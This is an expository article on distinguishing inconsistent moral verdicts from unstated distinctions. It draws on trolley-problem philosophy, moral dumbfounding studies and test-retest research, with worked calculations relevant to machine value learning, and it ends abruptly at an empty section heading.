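# Telling inconsistent moral verdicts from distinctions people cannot state

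## What makes two moral verdicts inconsistent

A moral verdict is a person's judgement that an act in a described case is permissible, wrong or required. People sometimes reach opposite verdicts on two cases that look alike, but often cannot say what the difference is. Such a pair, whether from one person or a whole population, is a split verdict. Moral philosophers have argued about split verdicts for decades, because verdicts on cases are a large part of their evidence for and against general principles. Psychologists study them to learn how moral judgement works.

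A split verdict may be a mistake that people ought to correct, or it may reflect a distinction that matters but that nobody has yet put into words. A value learner is a machine system that infers what people value from their choices, ratings or judgements. When its data contain a split verdict, it can either fit a simpler rule that treats both cases alike (smoothing) or continue to treat them differently (preserving). The right choice depends on whether the people were mistaken.

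### The switch and the footbridge

The best-known split verdict concerns a runaway trolley. The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced an early version in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot compared this with a case in which rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge produces a culprit for some crime. The judge can only do so by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both cases trade one life for five. Foot expected readers to say at once that the driver should steer towards the one man, but expected most of them to be appalled at the idea of framing an innocent man.

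The versions most people now know come from the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who replaced the driver with a bystander in *The Trolley Problem* (1985). In the switch case, the driver has fainted, and the bystander can throw a switch that turns the trolley away from five workmen and onto one. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track, next to a very large man leaning over the railing, and can shove him into the trolley's path so that his body stops it before it reaches the five. Everyone Thomson asked about the footbridge case said that pushing the man was impermissible. Everyone also said that Foot's driver may turn the trolley. Thomson thought the bystander may turn it too, though some people feel uneasy about this.

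Later surveys found the same pattern in a weaker form. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website. On average across countries, 81% endorsed sacrificing the one person in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case, which is far more support for pushing than Thomson encountered. The visitors were volunteers, and the researchers estimated that a third of them were young, college-educated men. But in all 42 countries, more people endorsed the sacrifice in the switch case than in the footbridge case.

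Because each person answered both questions, these percentages also limit how many people could have given a split verdict, accepting turning but rejecting pushing. If 81 people in 100 accepted turning and only 51 accepted pushing, at least 30 must have given the split verdict. At most 49 could have, since only 49 rejected pushing. The split verdict was therefore common in this sample, but fewer than half of the people gave it.

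Jiang and Harvey (2025) found a similar pattern in a smaller, more recent study, *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*. They asked English and Chinese participants to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to act. Both groups were more willing to flip the switch than to push, even when the trolley would only injure people, with no lasting consequences. These ratings are not quite verdicts, since people may do what they think is wrong. But participants estimated how many people out of 100 would find each act acceptable, and those estimates were also higher for flipping the switch.

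### Why the two verdicts do not contradict each other

A contradiction consists of asserting and denying the same thing. "Turning the trolley is permissible" and "pushing the man is not permissible" are about two different acts, so both can be true, just as parking can be legal on one street and illegal on the next. To get a contradiction out of them one has to add two more claims:

1. Turning the trolley onto the one person is permissible.
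2. Pushing the man off the footbridge is not permissible.
3. If two acts differ in no morally relevant respect, then either both are permissible or neither is.
4. Turning the trolley and pushing the man differ in no morally relevant respect.

Claims 1, 3 and 4 together imply that pushing is permissible, which contradicts claim 2. Any three of the four claims are consistent. In this argument, a relevant difference between two cases is one that justifies judging them differently.

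Claim 3 is the principle that one should judge like cases alike. Hardly anyone rejects it, and accepting it commits a person to little. McMahan (2013), in *Moral Intuition*, cites it as an example of a merely formal principle, since it does not specify which cases are alike. Someone who rejected it would have to hold that one act is wrong and another is fine even though nothing about either act explains the difference. That leaves three ways to resolve the inconsistency.

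One response is to revise the verdict on the switch, as Thomson herself eventually did in a 2008 paper. *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (Shaver 2011) sets out her argument and criticises it. Suppose the bystander could also turn the trolley onto himself. Morality does not demand that sacrifice, but if he declines to make it, he can hardly impose it on the other man. In the ordinary switch case he has no such option, yet most of us would have declined it, so most of us could not decently think ourselves entitled to turn the trolley. The rare person who would have accepted still kills someone without his consent, when doing nothing was permissible. If the argument works, turning the trolley is wrong, and we can explain both verdicts by saying that killing is worse than letting die.

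Shaver replies that an act may be right even if the person doing it is in no position to feel entitled to do it. Suppose I would not accept a blackened toenail to save five lives. That is discreditable, but I still ought to blacken somebody else's toenail rather than let five people die. As for consent, most people knew all along that the man on the side track had not agreed to die, and they still judged turning the trolley permissible. The toenail case seems hard to answer, so this solution seems to give up a verdict that most people hold with some confidence for an argument that they have good reason to doubt.

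The philosopher Peter Singer favours revising the verdict that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), he argued that if our moral intuitions are a biological residue of our evolutionary history, it is unclear why they should have any normative force. If so, we ought to discount our evolved horror at pushing a man to his death. The reason for turning the trolley, that one death is a lesser tragedy than five, also applies on the bridge. But an evolutionary origin cannot by itself discredit a verdict, since our concern for saving lives presumably has one too.

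A milder option is to withdraw the verdict on the footbridge case without reversing it, since someone with no opinion about that case has nothing left to reconcile. Simkulet (2013), in *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation*, passes on a warning from the philosopher Don Marquis against trusting moral intuitions in strange cases. The footbridge case is strange because it is hard to picture a man large enough to derail a trolley but perched so precariously that a bystander could push him off.

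Foot reconciled her verdicts on the driver and the judge by finding a relevant difference between their cases. She distinguished negative duties, such as the duty not to injure people, from positive duties to help them, and held that the negative ones are generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge must choose between injuring one man and failing to help five. Foot concluded that it is "not inconsistent of us" to judge the two cases differently.

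Thomson replied that this cannot explain the switch case. A bystander who does nothing injures nobody and merely lets five people die, yet it seems that he may turn the trolley. She proposed a difference with two parts. The bystander saves the five by making what threatens them threaten one person instead, and he does so by means that do not in themselves infringe anyone's rights. Sending a trolley down an empty track wrongs nobody, whereas toppling a man off a bridge wrongs him even if he lands unhurt. Philosophers still dispute whether this proposal succeeds, and Graham (2017) observes in *Thomson's Trolley Problem* that no solution is uncontroversial. Logic rules out keeping all four claims, but it does not determine which of the three ways out to take.

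### Formal and practical inconsistency

The philosopher Richmond Campbell, who developed some of these ideas with Victor Kumar, distinguishes formal from practical inconsistency. Beliefs are formally inconsistent when they cannot all be true. Two responses to similar cases are practically inconsistent when they would lead to incompatible actions if the two cases were the same case. These responses may be beliefs, but also emotions or motives, which are neither true nor false. Practical inconsistency therefore better describes people who feel torn about the trolley problem, since they have usually not worked through a step-by-step argument.

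Campbell's example comes from occupied Norway in the Second World War. Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter on the run, collapsed at a family's door, snow-blind and close to death. The mother concluded with great reluctance that they must surrender him to the Nazis, who would murder the whole family if they found him there. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Jan's position. The family found the thought of giving up Marius repellent. They could see no relevant difference between the two young men and came to feel bound to do all they could for Jan.

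One can write out the mother's change of mind as four beliefs that cannot all be true, as in the trolley argument. But Campbell thinks it more natural to say that she had two opposed responses and felt them clash, without first formulating any principle.

If someone's beliefs are formally inconsistent, at least one of them is false, but practically inconsistent responses can all be correct. A person's responses to the switch and the footbridge may clash and both be correct, provided that the cases differ in a relevant way the person has not noticed. The feeling of a clash also depends on how alike the cases look to the person judging them. The Norwegian family came to see Jan as a boy like Marius. A family that saw him as an outsider might have felt no clash, but that would not have made them any more justified.

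A person can be torn between two options without being inconsistent. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French. The student faced a single situation in which both options were good but he could not do both. He had not judged two similar cases differently, so finding a difference between cases or changing his mind about an earlier one would not have helped him.

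### Differences that exist and differences that matter

To defend different verdicts on two cases, a person has to name a difference between the cases that justifies the split. Pointing out that one case has a lever in it and the other has a bridge is not enough by itself. Any two cases differ in something, even if only the day of the week, so if any difference were good enough, no two verdicts could ever be inconsistent.

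Singer compares two children in danger. Most people think that they must pull a drowning child out of a nearby pond even if it ruins their clothes. Many of the same people think it acceptable to spend money on luxuries when it could have fed a starving child far away. Everyone agrees that the two cases differ in distance, but people dispute whether distance affects what one person owes another.

The survey by Awad and colleagues included a third case, also from Thomson. In this "loop" case, the side track curves back towards the five, so the trolley would still hit them if the one man's body did not stop it. Thomson thought that an extra bit of track could not make a major moral difference, but endorsement fell from 81% in the switch case to 72% in the loop case. This drop does not show whether people were responding to something morally irrelevant, or whether Thomson was wrong and it matters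 that the bystander now needs the man to be there.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that because people cannot state a relevant difference, there is none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003), people asked to justify their moral intuitions are often "dumbfounded" and find nothing to say in their defence. But people can follow a rule they cannot state. McMahan compares the search for moral principles to the search for the syntactic structures that govern our use of language, and suggests that the principles may unconsciously regulate our responses. An unstated distinction is a difference that reliably changes people's verdicts even though they cannot put it into words.

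Even specialists get stuck, sometimes after they have stated the difference between two cases. Thomson could state precisely how her cases differed, but she admitted that it was not clear to her why morality should make an exception for redirecting a burden from five people onto one. Being unable to explain a verdict doesn't show that it is sound either, since someone moved by an unnoticed prejudice may be just as unable to explain theirs.

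### Three explanations and two questions

There are three things that a split verdict might be, and they call for different treatment.

Random variation is patternless change in a person's answers to the same case. The person may be inattentive or have no settled view. Someone who accepts or rejects each case at random, with equal odds, will give a split verdict half the time, and half of those splits will be the unusual kind, accepting the push and rejecting the switch. In a large group the two kinds of split cancel out. Chance can therefore explain why a particular person gave a split verdict, but it can hardly explain a 30-point gap in the same direction in 42 countries.

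Distortion is the systematic influence of something morally irrelevant on verdicts. One kind is the framing effect, in which order, wording or presentation changes a verdict while the facts of the case stay fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the order in which people read hypothetical cases affects how they think about them, even if they are professional philosophers. Other distortions do not come from presentation. McMahan's example is white people in the American South before the Civil War, the vast majority of whom thought it obvious that slavery was justified. He traces the belief to self-interest, which they could ignore because everyone around them shared it. A distortion can evidently be stable and widespread, and the people subject to it can be sincere.

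The remaining possibility is that the verdicts diverge because the cases differ in a way that justifies judging them differently, whether or not anyone can say what the difference is.

One split can mix all three. Imagine that 40 people accept turning the trolley and reject pushing the man. Six of them were guessing and would answer differently next week. Ten reacted to the word "push" and would accept the same act if it were described more neutrally. The other 24 object to using a man's body to stop the trolley, and suppose they are right. Anyone who accepts or rejects the split as a whole will be wrong about some of these people. Both the wording and the use of the man's body can also affect a single person's verdict.

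Two separate questions sort the explanations out:

- Is the split systematic? That is, does it follow a pattern that returns when people judge the cases again?
- Does whatever drives it matter morally?

A split between two moral verdicts is random variation if it is not systematic. A systematic split is distortion if its cause is morally irrelevant; otherwise, people are responding to a relevant difference.

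Experiments can show whether verdicts follow a pattern and identify its cause. Psychologists have tried to do this for trolley cases by testing whether people's verdicts differ because of physical force or because the victim is used as a means. But experiments cannot show that the cause deserves any weight, since even the slaveholders' verdicts would have passed every test of stability.

People can also easily credit a feature with importance that belongs to something else. Foot pointed out that in real life the man on the track might find a foothold and survive, and the driver would not then finish him off. The judge needs his victim dead, so he would have to try again if the hanging failed. Aiming at a death thus tends to go with a more certain death, and the certainty plainly matters. Foot asked whether the aim itself matters when the deaths are equally certain. *On the Equivalence of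 Trolleys and Transplants* (Nye 2014) asks much the same about the difference between attacking someone directly and harming them as a side effect. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim* raises a broader doubt, objecting that distinctions such as the one between doing and allowing harm are not important, in the right way, to the people who stand to be harmed. Philosophers also disagree about how much verdicts about cases should count in answering such doubts. Peter Unger and Frances Kamm, for instance, start with very different degrees of trust in them.

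## Check that people judged the case as it was written

Before explaining a split verdict, researchers need to check that people judged the cases as written. Readers fill in details, and they sometimes don't believe what they read. Someone reading the footbridge case may imagine that the trolley would carry on through the large man, or that the five workmen would hear it and jump clear. She has then judged a case in which the push kills a man for little or no benefit. Her two verdicts differ because she imagined different facts in each case, so there is no moral inconsistency to explain.

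She might care only about the number of deaths. Suppose she gives the push a 30% chance of stopping the trolley and thinks the five have a 50% chance of escaping unaided. Pushing then saves 5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75 lives on average and kills one person. If she never doubts that the switch works, turning the trolley saves 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 lives on average and kills at most one. She therefore accepts turning and rejects pushing by the same rule. But her doubts have to be serious. If she were sure that the five would otherwise die, any chance of success above one in five would justify the push by her rule. Milder doubts could still sway people who would kill only if they expected to save many more lives than they took.

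People add such assumptions even when told not to. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), Hauser, Cushman and colleagues told visitors to a website to answer solely from the information provided. Among people judging their first case, 89% thought that a passenger may turn a runaway train onto one person to save five, but only 11% thought that a bystander may shove a heavy man in front of it. The researchers then read justifications from 597 people who had accepted turning the train and rejected shoving the man. They set aside 267 that were blank or relied on an added assumption, such as that a man's body cannot stop a train, that the five would hear it coming, or that somebody could sacrifice himself instead. Since some of the 267 were blank, at most 45% of people volunteered an assumption. But the researchers did not ask the other 330 what they had pictured,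 and some of them may have made similar assumptions without mentioning them.

### What people think will happen

Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, asked people for their own probability estimates. Each of 112 online participants read one of two stories. In the car story, the reader is driving a truck towards a stopped car with five people inside, near a cliff, and can swerve into one bystander instead. In the hostage story, the reader must either push an innocent companion off a cliff or let a gangster shoot five hostages. In the car story, 82% of participants thought killing the one was morally better, compared with 47% in the hostage story. Participants also thought the five were much more likely to survive if the one was killed in the car story than in the hostage story.

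This experiment had two weaknesses. Participants had read only about who would die, not about who would live. They had also chosen before they estimated, so they might have adjusted their estimates to fit their choices. Shou and Song corrected both in a second experiment with 401 people. They stated who would live, had some participants estimate first, and gave others a third option in which nobody died. About nine in ten of those took the third option, which left them no reason to defend killing or refusing to kill. The estimates hardly differed between the groups. In Shou and Song's regression, the average estimated chance that the five would survive was about 74% if the driver swerves and 40% if the companion goes over the cliff, although participants had read in both stories that the five would not die.

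If we assume the five live or die together, these averages give the expected deaths for each choice. In the car story, about two people die if the one is killed and about four if nothing is done. In the hostage story, about four die either way. On these estimates the push saves hardly anyone, so a person who only counted lives could easily refuse. When Shou and Song included the estimates in their analysis, the type of story still helped predict choices in the first experiment but no longer clearly did so in the second.

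The hostage story differs from the footbridge case because the doubt is about whether a gangster will keep his word, rather than whether a man is heavy enough. Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, therefore used 18 dilemmas common in the literature, including the footbridge, and adjusted each so that killing one person would save five. Their 84 participants' choices again varied with their estimates, whether or not the killing was up close and personal. The team also describes earlier work by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who asked people what they would expect to happen in the real world. Those who expected worse results from an act endorsed it less, which Greene's team called "unconscious realism".

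Wording may be part of the problem. In a second study, Shou and colleagues found people less willing to endorse killing when they read that an outcome "will" happen than when they read that its probability was 100%. People often use "will" for what they merely expect. But plainer wording may not be enough. In the seven studies reported in *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, with 968 participants, Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues found that people substituted their own probabilities even after being told explicitly what an action would cause, and that these probabilities influenced their verdicts. The researchers concluded that a feature such as intention may work partly by changing how likely an outcome seems, so that a difference in perceived facts is mistaken for a moral difference.

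### The dispute over moral dumbfounding

Disbelief is also central to a long dispute about people who condemn an act and cannot say why. In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) reported interviews with about 30 students at the University of Virginia. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes the design. One of the three stories set the wrongness of theft against the need to save a loved one's life, and the researchers expected students to weigh the pros and cons calmly. The other two concerned incest and cannibalism. The students also received two offers, to drink juice that the experimenter had dipped a sterilised cockroach into and to sign away their soul after death. The researchers predicted that students would firmly reject the incest, the cannibalism and both offers but be unable to explain why.

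The best-known story concerns Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex while travelling in France. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it as a secret that makes them feel closer. When students called this wrong, the interviewer argued back, pointing out that nobody was harmed. Many students gave up one reason after another but kept the verdict. The share who called the act OK rose only from 20% at the start to 32% by the end. The researchers used the term moral dumbfounding for cases where people are puzzled but stubbornly keep a moral verdict without reasons to support it.

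In an interview with Sommers (2005), Haidt concluded that knowing that something is wrong and explaining why are "completely separate processes". Some students seemed flustered, but others were "comfortably dumbfounded" and calmly said that it was just wrong. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* quote a later finding by Haidt and Björklund that a distracting mental load made people dumbfounded more often but did not change their verdicts. If people had consciously reasoned their way to those verdicts, we would expect the load to have affected the verdicts too.

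Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, replied that most people do not believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable its claims were, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20). Every student rated at least one claim at 40 or lower.

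The team then interviewed 28 other students, this time giving them a list of possible reasons to choose from. Twenty-one condemned the act, and 19 of them then heard a speech that ended by assuring them that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the 19 changed their verdict, but 17 dropped at least one reason. In all, 15 students chose the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt that the act was wrong, which made them dumbfounded by Haidt's signs. Yet all 21 then said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. The interviewers pointed out the mismatch to 17 of them, who all agreed that they had been wrong to disown their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressure to do so, or had taken the assurance as an instruction to assume there was no harm.

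Some of the reasons the students dropped did not conflict with the assurance. Twelve had objected that the sex could have harmed the siblings, and one can condemn drunk driving for the same reason even when the driver gets home safely. Ten had appealed to a moral rule, and seven of those still said in the end that they had no strong reason. Evidently, some people who have several reasons will say they have none after an interviewer rules them out one by one.

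Royzman and colleagues next looked for someone who condemned the act but really had no reason to. They took verdicts from 53 students and, four weeks later, asked them what they believed about the story and about moral norms. Only 14 both accepted that the act was harmless and held that breaking a norm for fun is wrong only if it hurts somebody. Four of these 14 had condemned the act. In follow-up interviews, one reversed her verdict, one gave up the principle, and one explained that he had only been reporting the prevailing norm. The fourth kept all his answers and did not reconcile them, so the researchers put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53.

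Dividing by 53 makes their case look stronger than it is, because 39 of the students could not have qualified. Comparing the groups is more informative. About 82% of those 39 condemned the act, against 29% of the 14 who accepted that it was harmless and had no rule against it. Most of those 14, who judged the story as written and held that only harm makes such an act wrong, saw nothing wrong with it.

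### Reasons people accept and reasons they use

The psychologist Cillian McHugh and his colleagues have argued that moral dumbfounding is real, though less common than Haidt's interviews suggested. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), McHugh, McGann and colleagues repeated the interviews and recorded admissions of having no reason at a rate of 17%, and bare declarations such as "it's just wrong" at 9%. In computer versions of the task, 20% of a college sample and 16% of an online sample chose the answer admitting they had no reason. Deference to an interviewer can hardly explain those answers, although participants still had to read arguments against their verdict.

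In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues then challenged the way Royzman's team had excluded people, because agreeing with a reason does not show that one's verdict rests on it. In their example, Pat decides not to swim because changing and drying off is too much effort. His friend John adds that the beach will be crowded because of a surfing competition, and Pat says "exactly". The crowd is another reason not to swim, but it did not cause Pat's decision. They also objected that Royzman's follow-up interviews had applied social pressure of their own, by pointing out inconsistencies and inviting students to revise their answers.

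They therefore considered the reasons people gave in their own words. Under their rule, a person counts as having a reason only if she volunteers it and endorses it when asked. The table shows how many people chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" about Julie and Mark, first among all participants and then under each rule.

| Participants | Chose "no reason" | Excluding all who endorsed a reason | Excluding only those who also volunteered it |
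|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 20 | 0 of 14 | 8 of 52 |
| 111 | 21 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 61 |
| 502 | 88 | 9 of 84 | 52 of 294 |

In the first sample, 22 people said there was nothing wrong with the act, yet 12 of them also endorsed a supposed reason for condemning it. Endorsing a reason is therefore weak evidence that it affected someone's verdict.

In the other two samples, McHugh and colleagues also asked about boxing and contact sports. They reasoned that anyone who condemns Julie and Mark for risking harm should condemn these sports too. Only one of the 111 people volunteered the harm principle, endorsed it and applied it consistently. This test seems too strict, because a person can object to risking a family relationship for fun without objecting to boxing. The researchers acknowledge that people may follow narrower principles about harm.

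The right exclusion rule depends on the question. A psychologist asking whether verdicts rest on reasons should not credit people with reasons they merely agreed with. But someone who disbelieves the story has judged a different case, whether or not she mentioned her disbelief first, so the stricter exclusions are better here. Even with those exclusions, 11 people out of 118 condemned the act and admitted having no reason. A few people, then, do seem to accept the stated facts and reject the act without being able to give a reason. They may be responding to an unstated distinction or to a distortion, and their inability to give a reason is not evidence for either.

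Some people who cannot justify a verdict may be judging something other than the act. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were more often at a loss to justify condemning a harmless but offensive act than a harmful one. People were less often at a loss when they had to justify their judgement of the person who did the offensive act.

Some people also cannot give a reason for their verdict on the footbridge case. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked 42 people in China, 181 Indians and 253 people mainly from the Middle East and North Africa about the push. In each group, between 19% and 26% called it wrong but could not think of a reason, while about half said they had one. The researchers did not ask whether people believed the push would work, so we cannot tell how many had judged a different case, one in which the push might fail.

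### How to run the check

After each person gives a verdict, researchers should first ask them to describe the case in their own words, including what would have happened if nobody had acted. Someone who does not know the verdicts should then mark every fact the person added, such as an escape route or a push that fails. Researchers can also ask people what question they thought they were answering, since people may report the law or the prevailing norm instead of their own view. Shou and Song asked which action was "morally better" because they worried that "permissible" would make people think of law or convention.

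Researchers should then ask participants how likely the act is to save the five, how likely it is to kill the one, and how likely the five are to die if nobody does anything. The case should say that its outcomes are 100% certain, not just that they "will" happen. Half the participants should give their estimates before their verdict and half after, to show whether the order matters. Nobody should lecture them on the stated facts between the estimates and the verdict, since Royzman's interviews suggest that this changes what people are willing to say far more than what they believe.

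The last step is to recompute the split, most simply by dropping everyone who rejects the stated facts. In a hypothetical sample of 100 people, 80 accept turning the trolley and 50 accept pushing the man. Forty doubt that the push would work, and of those, 32 accept turning and 8 accept pushing. Among the other 60, 48 accept turning (80%) and 42 accept pushing (70%), so the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 10.

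Dropping people can leave very few, as when only 84 of McHugh's 502 participants passed the stricter exclusions. Those who take an odd story at its word may also be unusual in other ways. The alternative is to keep everyone and model their beliefs with a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together affect the odds of a yes:

log-odds of accepting the act = *a* + *bF* + *cS* + *dD*

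Here *F* is 1 for the footbridge and 0 for the switch, *S* is the person's estimate of how likely the act is to save the five, and *D* is their estimate of how likely the five are to die otherwise. The coefficient *b* measures the gap in verdicts that would remain if people thought both cases equally likely to turn out as described. If *b* is close to zero, the split came mostly from different beliefs about what would happen, but if it stays large, there is still a split to explain.

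### Where the check can mislead

People may add their assumptions after reaching the verdict. Hauser and colleagues suspected this had happened in the justifications they set aside. They cited a study by Cushman, Young and Hauser, which suggested that people add facts when they cannot otherwise explain their verdicts. Royzman and colleagues concede that many of their interviewees may have expected harm because they already thought the act was wrong. They reply that the students sincerely held the belief, wherever it came from. That is a fair answer to Haidt, but it does not justify the regression. If horror at pushing a man makes the push seem likely to fail, adjusting for the estimate removes part of the moral response being measured.

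Two findings suggest that people's beliefs about a case also influence their verdicts, and not only the reverse. People in Shou and Song's study who had chosen the harmless third option, and so had no choice to defend, gave much the same estimates as everyone else. And when researchers change the wording to make an outcome less certain, people become less willing to kill. Shou and colleagues found this when comparing "will" with "100%", and they cite Kortenkamp and Moore, who found it when comparing "might" with "will". Neither finding settles the matter for the footbridge case. A person with no choice to defend can still find the push repellent, and that alone may lower her estimate.

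The check can also miss people, because someone may accept the stated facts and still judge as though they were false. Royzman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read evidence linking risk-taking to success as a firefighter. The researchers then told them that the evidence was worthless, but they went on judging much as if the link were real. Moral verdicts may be just as hard to change. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues point out in *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas* that psychologists and philosophers usually specify outcomes as certain, whereas real moral choices almost always involve probabilities. In ordinary life, shoving people off high places injures them and rarely helps anyone, and some defenders of moral intuition think that our aversion to it reflects that risk. Someone with such an aversion could sincerely answer "100%"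 to every question about the footbridge and still be judging pushes in general.

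## Repeat and reword the cases to find unstable answers

Someone who takes a case exactly as written may still judge it differently next week. Researchers need to know how often this happens before they interpret different answers to two cases. The simplest way to find out is to ask the same people about the same case twice.

Since the facts are the same both times, a change of verdict must come from the person or the surroundings. People who remember their first answer may repeat it just to be consistent, which can hide some changes. Researchers therefore wait a few days, change the names in the story or shuffle the details.

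### How often answers change

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong ran this test on six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. They asked 288 people to judge all six twice, about a week apart. According to the summary in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), between 8% and 20% of participants, depending on the dilemma, switched sides on whether someone should make the sacrifice. The average was 14%.

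Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people are any steadier when they choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs of patients appeared in every session in a shuffled layout. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time for the three easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time for the three contested pairs. In one contested pair, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and the second 20, but the second had waited longer and would be able to work more hours. Accidental selections can't explain much of the inconsistency, since participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

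A larger, later study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), analysed 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to these pairs about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Their answers were steadiest when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less steady when the facts were evenly divided.

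Haste does not seem to be the main reason. In the contested pairs that Boerstler and colleagues used, answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer than the others, 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one pair. A better explanation is that these were close calls. Both teams estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact, using this model:

log-odds of choosing patient A = sum over all facts of *weight* × (*A's value* − *B's value*)

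The nearer this sum is to zero, the closer the call, and both teams found that people wavered more on closer calls. This finding could be circular, because someone who answers at random will get small weights, which make every pair look like a close call for that person. To address this, Boerstler and colleagues rescaled each person's weights to the same overall size, and the relationship remained (a correlation of 0.43 for the contested pairs).

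### Learning, fatigue and noise

A changed answer is not necessarily a mistake. People who have never thought about allocating kidneys may work out what they care about as they go along, which would make their later answers better. But they may also get bored and start looking at only one or two facts, and then their earlier answers are better. Anyone building a value learner would want to know which of these happened.

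Keswani and colleagues looked for signs of both. They fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, then sorted people by whether their answers to the repeated pairs were stable and whether their fitted models were stable.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few facts at first, and on fewer later |
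| Stable | Changing | 49 | Started with more facts, then relied on fewer |
| Changing | Stable | 55 | Relied on many facts throughout |
| Changing | Changing | 153 | Relied on the most facts, and kept changing their weights |

The dividing lines were the medians, so about half the participants had to count as unstable, however steady the sample was. The fitted models also exaggerate change. Boerstler and colleagues checked this with a simulated decision-maker that always applied the same fixed rule. Models fitted to its choices in different sessions still agreed on only about 89% of all possible pairs, compared with 80% to 83% for real people. Much of the apparent change in people's weights must therefore come from fitting a model to only 60 choices. But not all of it can, because Keswani and colleagues found that two sessions' models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were.

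The people who came to rely on fewer facts are the hardest to interpret. Keswani and colleagues point out that mental fatigue would produce this pattern, since concentrating on the most important fact saves effort. But people also simplify once they have made up their minds. Both explanations predict the same choices, and the researchers concluded that it is impossible to tell from choices alone why someone changed.

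Asking a third time also helps distinguish a lasting change of mind from random variation. Suppose someone gives one answer twice and the opposite answer once. If she has a settled view and occasionally slips, the odd answer is equally likely to come first, second or third. If she changed her mind once and stuck to it, the odd answer can only come first or last. Many people switching and then switching back therefore suggests random variation. Fatigue that builds up over the weeks could still look like a change of mind, but fatigue within a session should lift by the start of the next one. Presenting the case early and late in each session would show whether it does.

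Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked participants a third time, after another week. People who had changed an answer between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change it again, which we would not expect if they had reasoned their way to a new view. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. People do not always report accurately why they changed their minds, but most of the instability looks like noise, at least for sacrificial dilemmas.

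### How many splits chance would produce

A repeat test also indicates how many split verdicts to expect from chance alone. Suppose each person has a settled verdict on a case but gives the opposite answer with probability *e*, independently each time. The person's two answers differ when exactly one of them is off, so the share of people who change is

*e*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *e*)*e* = 2*e*(1 − *e*)

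In an invented example, researchers ask 200 people about the switch case twice, and 12% change their answer. If *e* is the chance that an answer is off, setting 2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.12 gives *e* ≈ 0.064. The footbridge case is equally unstable.

Now suppose that all 200 people have settled verdicts that treat the two cases alike. A person will then split only when one of their two answers differs from their settled verdict, which again has a probability of 12%. About 24 people should therefore split by chance. About 12 should accept turning the trolley and reject pushing the man, and about 12 should do the reverse.

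In fact 120 people split, and 115 of them accept turning and reject pushing. The number of people who split by chance would have a standard deviation of less than five, so 120 is about twenty standard deviations above the expected number. Even if all 200 had tossed a coin for every answer, only about 100 would have split, so random variation cannot explain the result. We would expect these figures if about 126 people had a settled split and the other 74 had none. Stray answers would hide the split in some of the 126 and make a few of the 74 appear to have one.

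The calculation still works if some people are less reliable than others. If 24% of people answer at random and the rest never waver, 12% will still change their answer on repetition and 12% will still split by chance. But it matters whether the two cases are equally unstable. Suppose all 200 people really accept both acts, but 4% change their answer about the switch on repetition and 20% change their answer about the footbridge. About 26 people will then split by chance, 22 in the usual direction and 4 in the other. A lopsided split is therefore weaker evidence than it looks when one case is much harder than the other. The total number of splits is a better guide, and researchers should repeat both cases rather than assume that one error rate fits both. Statistical models of the whole pattern of verdicts can use the same error rates.

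Published percentages don't all measure the same thing. The 14% average from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong is the share of people whose two answers fell on opposite sides, so it corresponds to an error rate of about 7.6%. The figures for the contested kidney pairs show how often an answer differed from the person's usual one, which is roughly the error rate itself. If everyone were equally unstable, rates of 12% to 14% on this measure would mean that a person's answers in any two sessions would differ 21% to 24% of the time.

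If 14% of people change their answers, chance would produce about 7 splits per 100 people in the usual direction, while the survey by Awad and colleagues found 30 or more. The two samples and scales differ, but answers would have to be far less stable than anyone has measured to produce that many splits by chance.

### Changing the order

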